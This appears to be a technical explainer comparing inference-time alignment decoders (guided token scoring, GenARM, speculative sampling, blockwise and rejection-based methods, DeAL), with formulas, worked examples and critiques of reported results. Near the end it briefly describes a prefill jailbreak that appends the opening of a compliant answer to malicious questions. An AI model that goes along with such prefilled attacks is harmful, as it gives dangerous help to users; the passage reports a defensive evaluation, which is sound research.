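The amount of steering may explain much of the disagreement. Mudgal and colleagues kept the KL divergence below 10 nats for a whole response. Liu and colleagues found that the older methods' rewards on summaries began to fall at a "token-level KL divergence" of 0.4. If that is an average per token, a 64-token summary had moved about 26 nats from the base model by then. The base model would have to generate about 200 billion responses to produce one typical of that decoder, compared with 22,000 at 10 nats. So a scorer trained on base-model text can do well in one set of experiments and badly in the other.

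The similarity of the models probably matters too. The new models in the PaLM 2 and Llama 3 tests came from the same families as the models that supplied the scorers' training data, and models in a family are likely to share much of their own training data and style. Moving to an unrelated family would be a harder test, which these experiments didn't include. They also didn't compare the transferred scorers with scorers trained for the new models. The transferred scorer was useful, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's reward by 12.8, but one trained on that model's own responses might have raised it by 13 or by 20.

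## How can every candidate token be scored cheaply?

Most scorers described so far evaluate one extended prefix at a time, so choosing among k candidate tokens takes k scorer runs. With a shortlist of 10 and a reward model as large as the base model, generating each token takes eleven model runs instead of one.

### Reading only the new token

The first way to save computation is to avoid reprocessing the prefix. In a causal Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, each token's internal representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The scorer can therefore store the prefix's representations and process only the new token. Deng and Raffel chose a causal reward model for this reason. With k candidates per step and an answer of m tokens, this reduces the number of tokens processed from the order of km² to km. For k = 10 and m = 128, the number falls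 from 82,560 to 1,280, excluding the prompt. The decoder still has to keep a copy of the stored representations for each candidate, so memory use grows with k.

How much the remaining work matters depends on the sizes of the base model and the scorer. With Deng and Raffel's scorer, decoding took 3.4 times as much computation as unguided decoding when the base model was GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much with LLaMA-65B. For PARGS with k = 10, Rashid and colleagues estimated that the extra arithmetic was 4.3 times the base model's for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B. Best-of-10 adds 9 times the base model's arithmetic, whatever the model's size.

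The PARGS estimates assume caching, so they count only one new token of scorer compute per candidate. But that scorer was a DeBERTa-v3, and DeBERTa models attend in both directions, so adding a token changes the representations of all the earlier ones. Unless Rashid and colleagues altered the network, it had to reprocess the whole text for each candidate, and the true overhead was higher. Their scorer for Zephyr-7B, the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, is causal, so it can use caching. By the same arithmetic, it adds about 1.9 times the base model's compute.

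### One pass for the whole vocabulary

A scorer can also rate the whole vocabulary in a single pass, as a language model does. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) compares the two designs. A V-style scorer takes "First, scrub" and returns one score, while a Q-style scorer takes "First," and returns a score for every possible next token, including "scrub" and "blot". The names come from reinforcement learning, where V is the value of a state and Q is the value of an action in a state. Deng and Raffel's scorer and FUDGE are V-style, while FaRMA is Q-style. A Q-style scorer processes one token per step, however long the shortlist is.

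The saving has a price, because the candidate token never passes through the layers of a Q-style network. The network condenses the prefix s into a vector h(s) of d numbers, and the score of token v is

score(v | s) = ⟨h(s), w⟩ + ⟨h(s), W e(v)⟩,

where e(v) is a fixed vector for the token, w and W are trained weights, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The first term scores the prefix, and the second scores the change that v makes to it. Now picture a table of scores with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. Its rank, the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows, can't exceed d. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

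Some rewards need a higher rank. Suppose a filter must reward each first name on a list of people when that person's surname follows, and penalize it when a surname from higher up the list follows. With 1,000 people, the reward table has a rank of at least 1,000, so no Q-style scorer of width 768 can fit it exactly. In a separate test, a V-style scorer fit data whose rank exceeded its width.

Toxicity and sentiment don't seem to need a score table whose rank exceeds the model's width. Troshin and colleagues ran Deng and Raffel's V-style scorers on every token in the vocabulary for a sample of prefixes, and the resulting tables had a numerical rank below that width. They also found that a low-rank table could fit the training data, but this is weaker evidence because most long prefixes occur only once in the data, and a rank-1 table can fit any set of rows that have just one known entry each.

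They then trained a Q-style scorer to copy the V-style one. An extra penalty pushed the second term toward zero for randomly drawn tokens, so that the scorer would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged for tokens it had rarely seen. This addresses the near-arbitrary scores that rare tokens received in *Value Augmented Sampling*. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the copy matched the original's tradeoff between toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. A Q-style scorer trained directly on the labelled text did slightly worse than the copy.

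These are easy cases for a Q-style scorer, since a single insult can make a comment toxic in almost any context. Helpfulness depends much more on the preceding text. Troshin and colleagues warn against using the Q-style design by default and note that *Value Augmented Sampling* got better results from V-style scorers.

### A reward shaped like a language model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward itself out of next-token scores. They define the reward of a response as its log-probability under a second language model, π_r, which they call an autoregressive reward model:

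r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r( y_t | x, y_<t ),

where y_<t is the response before token t. Training needs only the usual preference pairs of complete responses:

loss = −log σ( β_r · [ r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ] ).

The constant β_r, 0.05 in the main experiment, shrinks the differences to the Bradley-Terry scale. If the preferred response is 20 nats more probable than the rejected one under π_r, the scaled gap is 1, which predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. DPO's loss is similar but uses the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and those of a fixed reference model. GenARM leaves out the reference, so the same π_r can guide any base model with the same vocabulary. Training π_r took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of the same size.

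At each step, the decoder multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales:

π(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^λ.

Suppose π_r gives "scrub" 0.2, "blot" 0.7 and "call" 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At λ = 1, multiplying the two probabilities for each token gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02, so the decoder picks "blot" 64% of the time. This takes one pass through each model and no shortlist. To balance several preferences, GenARM multiplies in one reward model for each, while *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward model that takes the desired balance as an input.

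In the main experiment, π_r started as a copy of the base model, the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from the ARGS experiments. If training had changed nothing, λ = 1 would have squared the base model's probabilities, equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Some of GenARM's effect may therefore come from sharper sampling rather than from preferences. A comparison with the base model at that temperature would separate the two.

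### The theorem and the sampler

Writing a reward as a log-probability looks like a severe restriction, since log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities must sum to one. Theorem 3 of the GenARM paper shows that nothing is lost. Take any reward function r and define

π_r(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Σ_z exp( r(x, z) ),

where the sum runs over all responses z. Its logarithm differs from r by the log of the denominator, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Neither people's predicted choices nor the response-level optimum depends on such a constant, so the two rewards are equivalent. (The sum has to be finite, which a limit on response length guarantees if the rewards are finite.)

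According to an appendix, there is only one π_r for each class of equivalent rewards. This is an advantage over ARGS, because the rewards of the finished responses determine every next-token probability. The theorem assumes a π_r of unlimited flexibility, but Troshin and colleagues point out that a real one has the rank limit of any Q-style scorer.

The theorem covers the full-response formula, in which the probability of a response is proportional to p(y | x) · π_r(y | x)^λ. GenARM samples with the tokenwise rule instead, and the two can give the same response different probabilities. Xu and colleagues support the replacement by citing earlier methods that combine the next-token probabilities of several language models.

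Suppose the base model and the reward model both give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A has one possible ending, and B has two, each with probability 0.5 under both models. At λ = 1, the full-response formula gives the A response a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and each B response a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so A's probability is 0.25 / 0.375, or two thirds. The tokenwise rule gives A and B the same weight, 0.5 × 0.5, so A's probability is one half. Stronger guidance widens the gap. At λ = 3, A's probability is 89% under the full-response formula and still one half under the tokenwise rule.

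The missing piece is what happens after the first token. Summing the full-response formula over all endings gives

q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^λ · M(s + v),

where M is the base model's average of π_r(ending)^λ over the possible endings. In the example M is 1 after A and 0.5 after B. The tokenwise rule leaves M out, so it is exact only when M is the same for every candidate.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues give another interpretation of the token scores. If people judge responses by regret, meaning how far the choices in a response fell short of the best ones available, earlier work implies that a model trained with this loss learns the optimal advantage function of a maximum-entropy reinforcement-learning problem. This function already accounts for a token's effect on everything that follows. But the policy in that problem gets a bonus for randomness and has no base model to stay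 close to. In the example, the two endings after B get a bonus of log 2, which exactly cancels their lower reward, so A and B score the same. With a penalty for leaving the base model, that bonus disappears and A is better. The appendix therefore explains why π_r gives A and B equal probability, but it doesn't show that multiplying by π_r at each token reproduces the full-response formula.

Leaving M out may help in practice. Each further token multiplies the ending's probability by a number below one, so M is tiny for a candidate that leaves 100 tokens to write and 1 for one that ends the response. If π_r resembles an ordinary language model, exact sampling at λ = 1 would probably produce very short answers. The tokenwise rule avoids this, and GPT-4 judged its replies to be about as good as DPO's.

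### Token rewards from two prompts

GenARM's loss constrains only the total reward for a response, so the model has to learn each token's contribution from many preference pairs. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that this spreads credit onto neutral words such as "and". They instead use the base model to measure each token's importance directly.

One method gives the base model two instructions, one to be helpful, accurate and polite, and the other to be less helpful and leave out critical information. It takes the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of each response token in the preference data under the two instructions. It then divides by the average difference and applies the tanh function, which maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the smoothing constant is 1, a token with twice the average difference gets 0.96 and a token with a quarter of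 it gets 0.24. Scores below a threshold become zero. The remaining scores are positive if people preferred the response and negative if they rejected it.

Because of the absolute value, the reward's sign depends only on the label for the whole response. If a preferred answer contains one evasive sentence, the words most typical of the unhelpful instruction still get positive rewards. PARGS has the same weakness, though LLMdoctor ignores the words that make no difference.

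A smaller "doctor" model then learns from these rewards through a method borrowed from generative flow networks, which train a model to sample objects in proportion to their reward. Each prefix s has a flow F(s) = Q(s) · V(s), where Q comes from the token rewards and V is learned. The loss penalizes any stretch of text from prefix s to a longer prefix s′ for which

log F(s′) − log F(s) ≠ Σ log doctor(token),

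with the sum running over the tokens in between. A 128-token response has 8,256 such stretches. The condition resembles path consistency, the rule that soft values obey, but the base model's probabilities don't appear in it.

As written, the balance condition doesn't make the doctor depend on the rewards. Any doctor model gives zero loss if V(s) is set to the doctor's probability of the prefix divided by Q(s). The proof that the doctor samples in proportion to reward assumes that the flow at the end of a response equals the reward. That requirement would fix this, but the training loss doesn't include it. A second loss does push V higher for better-rewarded tokens, but removing it lowered the win rate against DPO by only 3 points, compared with 8 for removing the balance condition. So something else, perhaps a fixed final value, probably makes the doctor depend on the rewards in practice.

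At decoding time, LLMdoctor uses GenARM's rule with an extra exponent on the base model's probabilities. This exponent can undo the sharpening described earlier, but M still plays no part in the rule. Shen and colleagues also prove that the base model imitates the smaller reward model in the limit of infinite guidance strength. They present this ceiling as a flaw of earlier methods, but the proof covers only that limit and applies equally to their own decoding rule.

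### Seconds, not operations

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on one GPU, each generating 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size.

| Method | What the scoring requires | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | one reward-model pass per token | 7.28 |
| ARGS | ten candidates per token | 7.74 |
| CARDS | several sampled segments for each one kept | 87.09 |
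| Transfer Q* | ten 20-token endings per token | 130.53 |

GenARM's speed advantage over ARGS is only 6%, although ARGS's reward model has to score ten times as many new tokens. A GPU can process ten candidates in parallel in nearly the same time as one, so a single user hardly notices the difference. On a server whose GPUs are already full, the extra computation would take capacity from other users' requests, so GenARM's advantage should be much larger.

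Steps that must run one after another still add to decoding time. Even in this shortened version, Transfer Q* generates 20 more tokens before it can choose one, and it took 18 times as long as GenARM. CARDS has to regenerate any segment it rejects.

### Letting a small model write the draft

Speculative sampling reduces the number of sequential passes. A language model needs 128 passes to write 128 tokens, but it needs only one to compute the probabilities of 128 tokens that are already written. A small draft model therefore writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The decoder accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/d), where p and d are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give it. At the first rejection, the decoder discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gives less probability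 than the large model does.

Suppose the draft model gives "scrub" a probability of 0.6, "blot" 0.2 and "call" 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The decoder always accepts "blot" and "call" when the draft model proposes them, and accepts "scrub" with probability 5/6. It therefore rejects a tenth of all proposals and replaces each with "blot", so the final probabilities exactly match the large model's.

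Standard speculative sampling reproduces the target model's distribution exactly, so it removes any preference the draft model has learned. Preference training also makes the draft model less useful for speeding up decoding. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the acceptance rate for OPT-6.7B fell from 33% to 8% when its draft model had been through preference training. The paper's method needs no separate reward model. It uses two versions of the draft model, d before DPO training and d_r after it. The decoder drafts with d_r but accepts with probability min(1, p/d), where p is the target model's distribution. The aim is to sample from p · d_r / d, which scales each token's probability by the same factor as DPO did in the small model.

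Li and colleagues claim to prove that this recovers the response-level optimum. Their proof treats a response as a single token and assumes that p · d_r / d already sums to one, which it generally doesn't. In the carpet example, suppose d_r is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The products are 0.167, 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to 1.267, so the target probability of "blot" is 0.9 / 1.267, or 71%. The published algorithm gives it 63%. Dividing the acceptance ratio by that sum and adjusting the replacement rule to match would fix the error for a single token, and all three models already output the probabilities needed to compute the sum. GenARM's gap would remain over a whole response.

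The table shows the average score from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model and the time per response, for replies of up to 128 tokens to HH-RLHF prompts. N was 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for the OPT models.

| Base model | No guidance | Best-of-N | Standard speculative | Reward-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s) | 5.74 (7.6 s) | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s) | 2.00 (3.1 s) | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
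| OPT-13B | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s) | 3.85 (14.9 s) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The reward-shifted method was 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N and 40% to 65% slower than unguided decoding. It is fast mainly because it generates only one response and runs no reward model. Drafting adds little speed. With OPT-6.7B, the large model still made 115 passes, so each pass produced about 1.1 tokens.

The quality scores are less reliable. Standard speculative sampling should produce the same distribution as unguided decoding, yet its score was 1.21 lower on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B. Noise or an implementation fault of that size could account for most of the reward-shifted method's gains of 0.67 and 0.93 on those models.

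Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model but draft whole steps of a solution to a maths or science problem. The draft model writes n versions of the next step, and each gets the score

r + (1/λ) · log( p / d ),

where r is the score from a process reward model, and p and d are the probabilities of the step under the large model and the draft model. The second term corrects for the draft model having written the text, as the importance weights in Transfer Q do. The decoder samples one version by a softmax over the scores. If its score is below 0.5, the large model writes n versions of its own and the decoder picks among those by reward.

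The decoder kept 77% to 92% of the drafted steps, but the time per problem fell by 17% to 28% compared with having the large model write every version. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and the draft models fewer than 2 billion, so scoring used up much of the time that drafting saved. At the strength used, λ = 20 with rewards of up to 1, the method's theoretical guarantee would also require more than 10¹⁷ samples to come within 0.7 nats of the optimal distribution for a single step, and the experiments used at most 256.

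## What is gained by choosing blocks of text instead of single tokens?

Guided speculative inference scores a whole step of a solution at once. Blockwise controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced alongside their tokenwise method, does the same with ordinary text in blocks of a fixed length. The decoder repeats three steps:

1. The base model writes K separate continuations of M tokens each.
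2. The prefix scorer scores the prefix with each continuation attached.
3. The decoder keeps the highest-scoring continuation and discards the rest.

It stops when the block it keeps contains the end-of-sequence token.

A block gives the scorer more text to judge than a single token does. For example, "First, scrub with hot water" and "First, scrub nothing: blot it" are easy to tell apart, even though both begin with "First, scrub".

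The rule has no λ, so K and M set the strength of the guidance. If M is the length of the whole response, the method is best-of-N. If M is 1, the decoder samples K single tokens and keeps the one with the highest score. In the carpet example with K = 2, it picks "blot" if either sample is "blot", which happens 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time. It picks "scrub" only if both samples are "scrub", which happens 25% of the time. The probabilities of "scrub", "blot" and "call" are 25%, 51% and 24%, close to the 30%, 50% and 20% from tokenwise guidance at λ = 0.5.

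Choosing blocks lets the reader see text sooner than best-of-N, which has to finish every candidate before showing any of a 256-token answer. With 32-token blocks, the first text appears after 32 tokens and the rest follows 32 tokens at a time. With K candidates, the base model generates K × 256 tokens either way. Choosing blocks also takes fewer candidates. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer replies, blockwise decoding with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

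### What each choice costs in KL divergence

To see how far best-of-N moves the text, rank the base model's possible responses by reward and let u be the share of them that a sampled response beats. For one sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of K samples its density is K·u^(K−1), so the divergence from the base model is

KL = ∫ K u^(K−1) · log( K u^(K−1) ) du = log K − (K − 1)/K.

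Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treat as exact, is only an upper bound. They also proved that it is accurate when the K samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at K = 100 and keeps growing with K.

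In blockwise decoding each block can cost this much, and the costs add up. For a response of L tokens,

KL ≤ ⌈L/M⌉ · ( log K − (K − 1)/K ).

With K = 4, each choice costs up to 0.64 nats. For a 256-token answer, the bound depends on the block length as follows:

| Block length (tokens) | Number of choices | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 8 | 5.1 |
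| 16 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 20.4 |

With 16-token blocks, the bound already exceeds the 10 nats to which Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons.

The extra KL divergence brings a higher reward if the scorer is good. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the base model, and each of eight blocks makes an equal, independent and normally distributed contribution to it. With a perfect scorer, keeping the best of four candidates at every block raises the expected reward by 2.9, with a KL divergence of at most 5.1 nats. Best-of-N has the same KL bound at N = 440 and raises the reward by 3.0, so the two trade-offs are nearly equal, but blockwise decoding generates about a hundredth of the text. Shorter blocks don't worsen the trade-off in this idealized case. Halving the block length doubles the KL divergence and multiplies the gain by √2, and the highest gain any method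 could reach also grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Why shorter blocks did worse

Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size in their sixth experiment, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness on PaLM 2-XXS. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. They didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the efficiency gain over best-of-N would disappear.

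Errors in the scorer would produce this result. Two 4-token continuations of the same prefix usually differ little in value, so an error of a given size is more likely to reverse their order. The idealized example can include this effect if each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the block length. With 32-token blocks, the decoder then gets 58% of the gain that a perfect scorer would give at the same KL divergence, compared with 24% for 4-token blocks. Real errors probably shrink somewhat when the candidates are nearly identical, so the example exaggerates the loss.

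Mudgal and colleagues' measurement of KL divergence could also contribute, because they plotted an upper bound for blockwise decoding instead of the actual divergence. The bound is loose when sampled blocks repeat, as short blocks often do. If two samples agree on each token 80% of the time, two 8-token blocks match 17% of the time, while two 32-token blocks match less than 0.1% of the time. The plot may therefore place short blocks further from the base model than they are. The scorer's errors make the direction of the result plausible, but its size is uncertain.

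### Accepting or rejecting a segment

CARDS, from Li and colleagues, samples one segment at a time and decides whether to keep it. A segment ends where the next-token entropy crosses the threshold described earlier, or after about 32 tokens. The reward model then scores the prefix s with the segment attached, and the decoder accepts the segment with probability

min( 1, exp( λ [ r(s + segment) − τ ] ) ).

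If a segment is rejected, the base model writes another. Li and colleagues used λ = 1.4 (they write it as 1/β, with β = 0.7). The threshold τ starts halfway between the prompt's score and a final goal, then rises to the goal as the response gets longer. With a goal of 8.5 and a prompt that scores 2.5, τ starts at 5.5 and reaches 7 at the midpoint. At that point, a segment that scores 6.3 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 7 or more is always accepted.

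This is approximate rejection sampling. Exact rejection sampling would set τ to the highest reachable reward, and the decoder would reject nearly every segment. With a lower τ, a segment that scores 12 is no more likely to be accepted than one that scores 7, whereas blockwise controlled decoding always picks the higher-scoring segment.

In Li and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF with LLaMA-7B, CARDS generated 833 tokens and ran the reward model 39 times per response of up to 128 tokens. It took 76 minutes per 100 responses, compared with 235 for best-of-20 and 239 for ARGS. Xu and colleagues instead found ARGS eleven times faster than CARDS. ARGS took about 140 seconds per response in Li and colleagues' test and 8 in Xu and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues gave ARGS a shortlist of 40 tokens instead of 10, but that alone can't explain the difference. Their ARGS implementation probably didn't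 score the shortlist in one batch. CARDS is clearly faster than best-of-20, but whether it is faster than ARGS depends on the implementation.

GPT-4 rated the CARDS replies from LLaMA-7B 6.28 out of 10, compared with 5.26 for unguided decoding and 5.80 for best-of-20. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores were 7.65, 7.05 and 7.45. CARDS also raised the guiding reward on Mistral from 5.05 to 12.49, but the reward model built for LLaMA-7B scored the guided and unguided Mistral replies almost the same, at 6.14 and 6.05. Most of the 7-point gain is therefore specific to the reward model that guided decoding.

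Li and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately:

- **Where to cut.** Ending segments at full stops gave slightly better replies than the entropy rule on Mistral (7.80 against 7.66 from GPT-4), but needed 55% more generated tokens. The entropy rule seems to save work more than it improves judgment.
- **When to accept.** A strict cutoff at τ raised the guiding reward from 8.71 to 9.01 on LLaMA-7B and increased the time by 60%.
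- **How strict to be.** The results for different values of λ don't fit the published rule. At λ = 0.5, a segment two points below τ should pass 37% of the time, so there should be few rejections. The decoder instead generated 1,083 tokens per response, more than at λ = 1.4, and the average reward was 3.50, below the unguided model's 5.80. Either the code differs from the formula or these runs had a fault.

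Segments of varying length are also awkward to generate in batches on a GPU, because the responses reach their segment boundaries at different steps. Li and colleagues tried ending all the segments in a batch together, based on the average entropy. With four responses per batch, the guiding reward on Mistral fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.48.

Fixed-length segments avoid this problem. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) kept the acceptance rule and rising threshold of CARDS but cut the text into equal segments. Its reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness had only 0.3 billion parameters. The paper compared STARS with best-of-N at N of about 10, which used similar computation, on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with GPT-4.1 judging each method against unguided decoding. STARS had the higher win rate in 10 of the 18 comparisons,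 and the average difference was 0.1 percentage points. No gap exceeded 3.2 points, and each win rate had a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the two methods performed about equally.

### Spending more on the opening

Blockwise decoding normally samples the same number of candidates for each block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaSearch, which varies the number. For 128-token replies in four blocks of 32, the uniform schedule samples 30 candidates per block. An exponential decay schedule samples 64, 32, 16 and 8, and the growth schedule reverses that order. All three generate 3,840 tokens, the same as best-of-30. Decay and growth also have linear and quadratic versions.

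The tests covered harmlessness (HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA), positive film reviews (IMDb) and school maths problems (GSM-8K, with blocks of 64 tokens). Each used 300 prompts. The table shows win rates against the unguided model, judged by GPT-4.1 and averaged over eight models. The figures for decay and growth are also averaged over their three versions.

| Dataset | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
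|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| IMDb | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM-8K | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Decay beat best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, the exception being Pythia-6.9B on maths. Most of the gain came from using blocks at all, since the uniform schedule beat best-of-30 by 4 to 8 points and decay added only 1 to 2 more. With the same amount of computation, the KL bound is 2.4 nats for best-of-30 and 9.7 for the uniform schedule, and best-of-N would need about 46,000 complete responses to match the higher bound. The table therefore shows that blocks allow more steering for the same computation. It doesn't show that they give better quality at the same KL divergence.

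Decay beat uniform in 25 combinations, and uniform won six:

- Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF and IMDb
- Mistral-7B on IMDb
- Pythia-6.9B on HarmfulQA
- the DPO-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HarmfulQA and GSM-8K

Growth beat decay twice, with the DPO-tuned Llama on HH-RLHF and with Pythia on GSM-8K. Neither reversal exceeded 2.5 points, about one standard error, so they are weak evidence about the individual models. Decay's overall lead over growth, 4 to 7 points, is better evidence that the opening matters, because the two schedules have the same compute and the same KL bound.

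### When early tokens deserve the budget

The first block often determines whether a reply to a dangerous question is a refusal or a set of instructions, and later blocks mostly continue it. The safety tests probably exaggerate this effect because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to judge only harmlessness. After a clear refusal, later blocks can do little to improve that judgment.

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* describes how one false statement early in a long answer can lead to others. Its method runs a hallucination detector on each segment and resamples any segment that fails.

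Quamar and colleagues attribute the benefit of decay to candidates varying less in later blocks. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance of the reward model's scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Sampling more candidates helps most where they differ most, but each further sample adds less, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also notes.

A rough calculation suggests that this variance alone can't justify the steep schedule. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 8, 30 and 64 samples is on average 1.42, 2.04 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the first block from 30 samples to 64 therefore gains 0.30 standard deviations. Cutting the last block from 30 to 8 loses 0.62, but the standard deviation there is at most half as large, so the loss is up to 0.31 on the first block's scale. The gain and loss roughly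 cancel, and cutting the third block to 16 samples loses more. The small measured advantage of decay over uniform must therefore come from something else, such as the lasting effect of an early refusal.

The reward model is also least reliable at the start. Its scores correlated with the final reward at 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Sampling more candidates for the first block makes the decoder more likely to find a good opening, but also more likely to pick one that the reward model overrates.

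Front-loading can fail when the important part comes late. Quamar and colleagues give the examples of a plot twist in a story and the final return statement in a program, but their tests included neither. On GSM-8K, where a solution can go wrong at any step, decay still did best on average, but three models did worse with guidance than without it. With decay, Llama-2-7B won 40% of comparisons against the same model without guidance, DeepSeek-7B 42% and Pythia 19%. Random scoring would have left these near 50%, so the search was favouring worse solutions. The reward model for this task scores text at step markers such as "Step 1", which some base models don't write.

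### Keeping a choice open

A blockwise decoder can't recover if it keeps the wrong opening. One remedy is to carry several partial answers forward. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo. The base model extends every partial answer by one block, and the decoder multiplies each answer's weight by a factor that depends on its reward. When a few answers hold most of the weight, the decoder draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates strong answers and drops weak ones. It does this when the effective number of answers, 1 / Σ w², is low, where the weights w sum to one. For example, four answers with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 1.9. The decoder also rewrites the last blocks of duplicates that have low rewards.

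The decoder in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) starts from a finished response instead. It picks a block boundary at random, regenerates the text from there, and accepts or rejects the result. If the base model writes the new ending, the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts it with probability min(1, exp(λ[r_new − r_old])), apart from a correction when the two responses have different numbers of boundaries. The reward model only has to score finished responses, but the reader has to wait for the whole response because any block might still change.

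## When is looking ahead or searching a tree worth it?

Lookahead generates extra text only to judge the current choice, then discards it, whereas a blockwise decoder scores text that it may keep. For example, the base model can draft one ending for "First, scrub" and another for "First, blot", so that the reward model can compare an answer about hot water with one about dry cloths. Transfer Q* drafts full endings, which makes it slow. Other methods draft only a short continuation, or search a tree of possible continuations.

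### One step of DeAL

Huang and colleagues base DeAL on A*, a search algorithm that ranks each path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. At each step, the decoder does the following:

1. It takes the base model's k most likely next tokens.
2. The base model extends each candidate by l more tokens, using greedy decoding.
3. Each candidate gets the total log P(y₁…y_t | x) + λ · h(x, y₁…y_{t+l}). Here P is the base model's probability for the text up to and including the candidate, and h is a score for that text with its draft attached.
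4. The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest total and discards the drafts.

The text before the candidate adds the same log-probability to every total, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and this method is the basic move followed by a greedy choice. The score h can come from a keyword check, a word count or a reward model.

In the carpet example, suppose λ = 1 and the greedy draft after "scrub" is the hot-water answer, with a reward of −2. The total for "scrub" is log 0.5 − 2 = −2.69. The totals for "blot" and "call" are −0.20 and −1.61, so the decoder picks "blot". The draft's reward is lower than both the average reward after "scrub", which is −1, and the soft value, which is 0.67. This is because the draft covers only one ending and misses the one in four that warns against scrubbing. Sampling several endings would give a better estimate but take several times as much compute.

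### What short drafts achieved

Huang and colleagues tested models on writing a sentence containing three to five given words, using k = 10 and l = 32. Compared with prompting alone, the share of sentences that contained every word rose from 62% to 80% for Falcon-7B-instruct, from 71% to 85% for MPT-7B-instruct and from 30% to 51% for Dolly-v2-3B.

For the ten-word summaries, Huang and colleagues used k = 5 and the same 32-token drafts. They note that 32 tokens cover about 11 words, just enough to show whether a summary will break the limit. When they left the limit out of the prompt, guided Falcon met it 44% of the time, compared with 73% when the prompt stated it. Human raters judged 48% of the summaries faithful to the article without the instruction, compared with 72% with it. Huang and colleagues found that without the instruction, the five candidate tokens rarely included the start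 of a good short summary, and lookahead can't make up for this because it only chooses among those candidates.

In a test of harmlessness, reward models of only 125 million parameters guided MPT-7B-instruct, and people labeled the replies. On HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions, 43% of unguided replies were harmless, compared with 63% with a safety prompt and 100% with guidance from a reward trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The same guidance raised the share of helpful replies to ordinary requests from 33% to 67%. Guiding for harmlessness alone cut helpful replies to 23%, and guiding for helpfulness alone cut harmless replies on HarmfulQ to 20%. All these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per test and a standard error of up to 9 points.

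Huang and colleagues also attacked the model by ending each malicious question with the first words of a compliant answer. Under this attack, 20% of replies were harmless with the safety prompt, compared with 73% with guidance from the harmlessness reward.

DeAL slows decoding, which the paper acknowledges and leaves for later work. In the keyword test, the base model drafts 10 × 32 = 320 tokens for every token it keeps, enough generation to produce 320 complete answers for best-of-N. The paper's reranking baseline gave harmless replies 40% of the time on HarmfulQ, but it chose among the outputs of a beam search, so it isn't clear how DeAL compares with best-of-N at equal compute.

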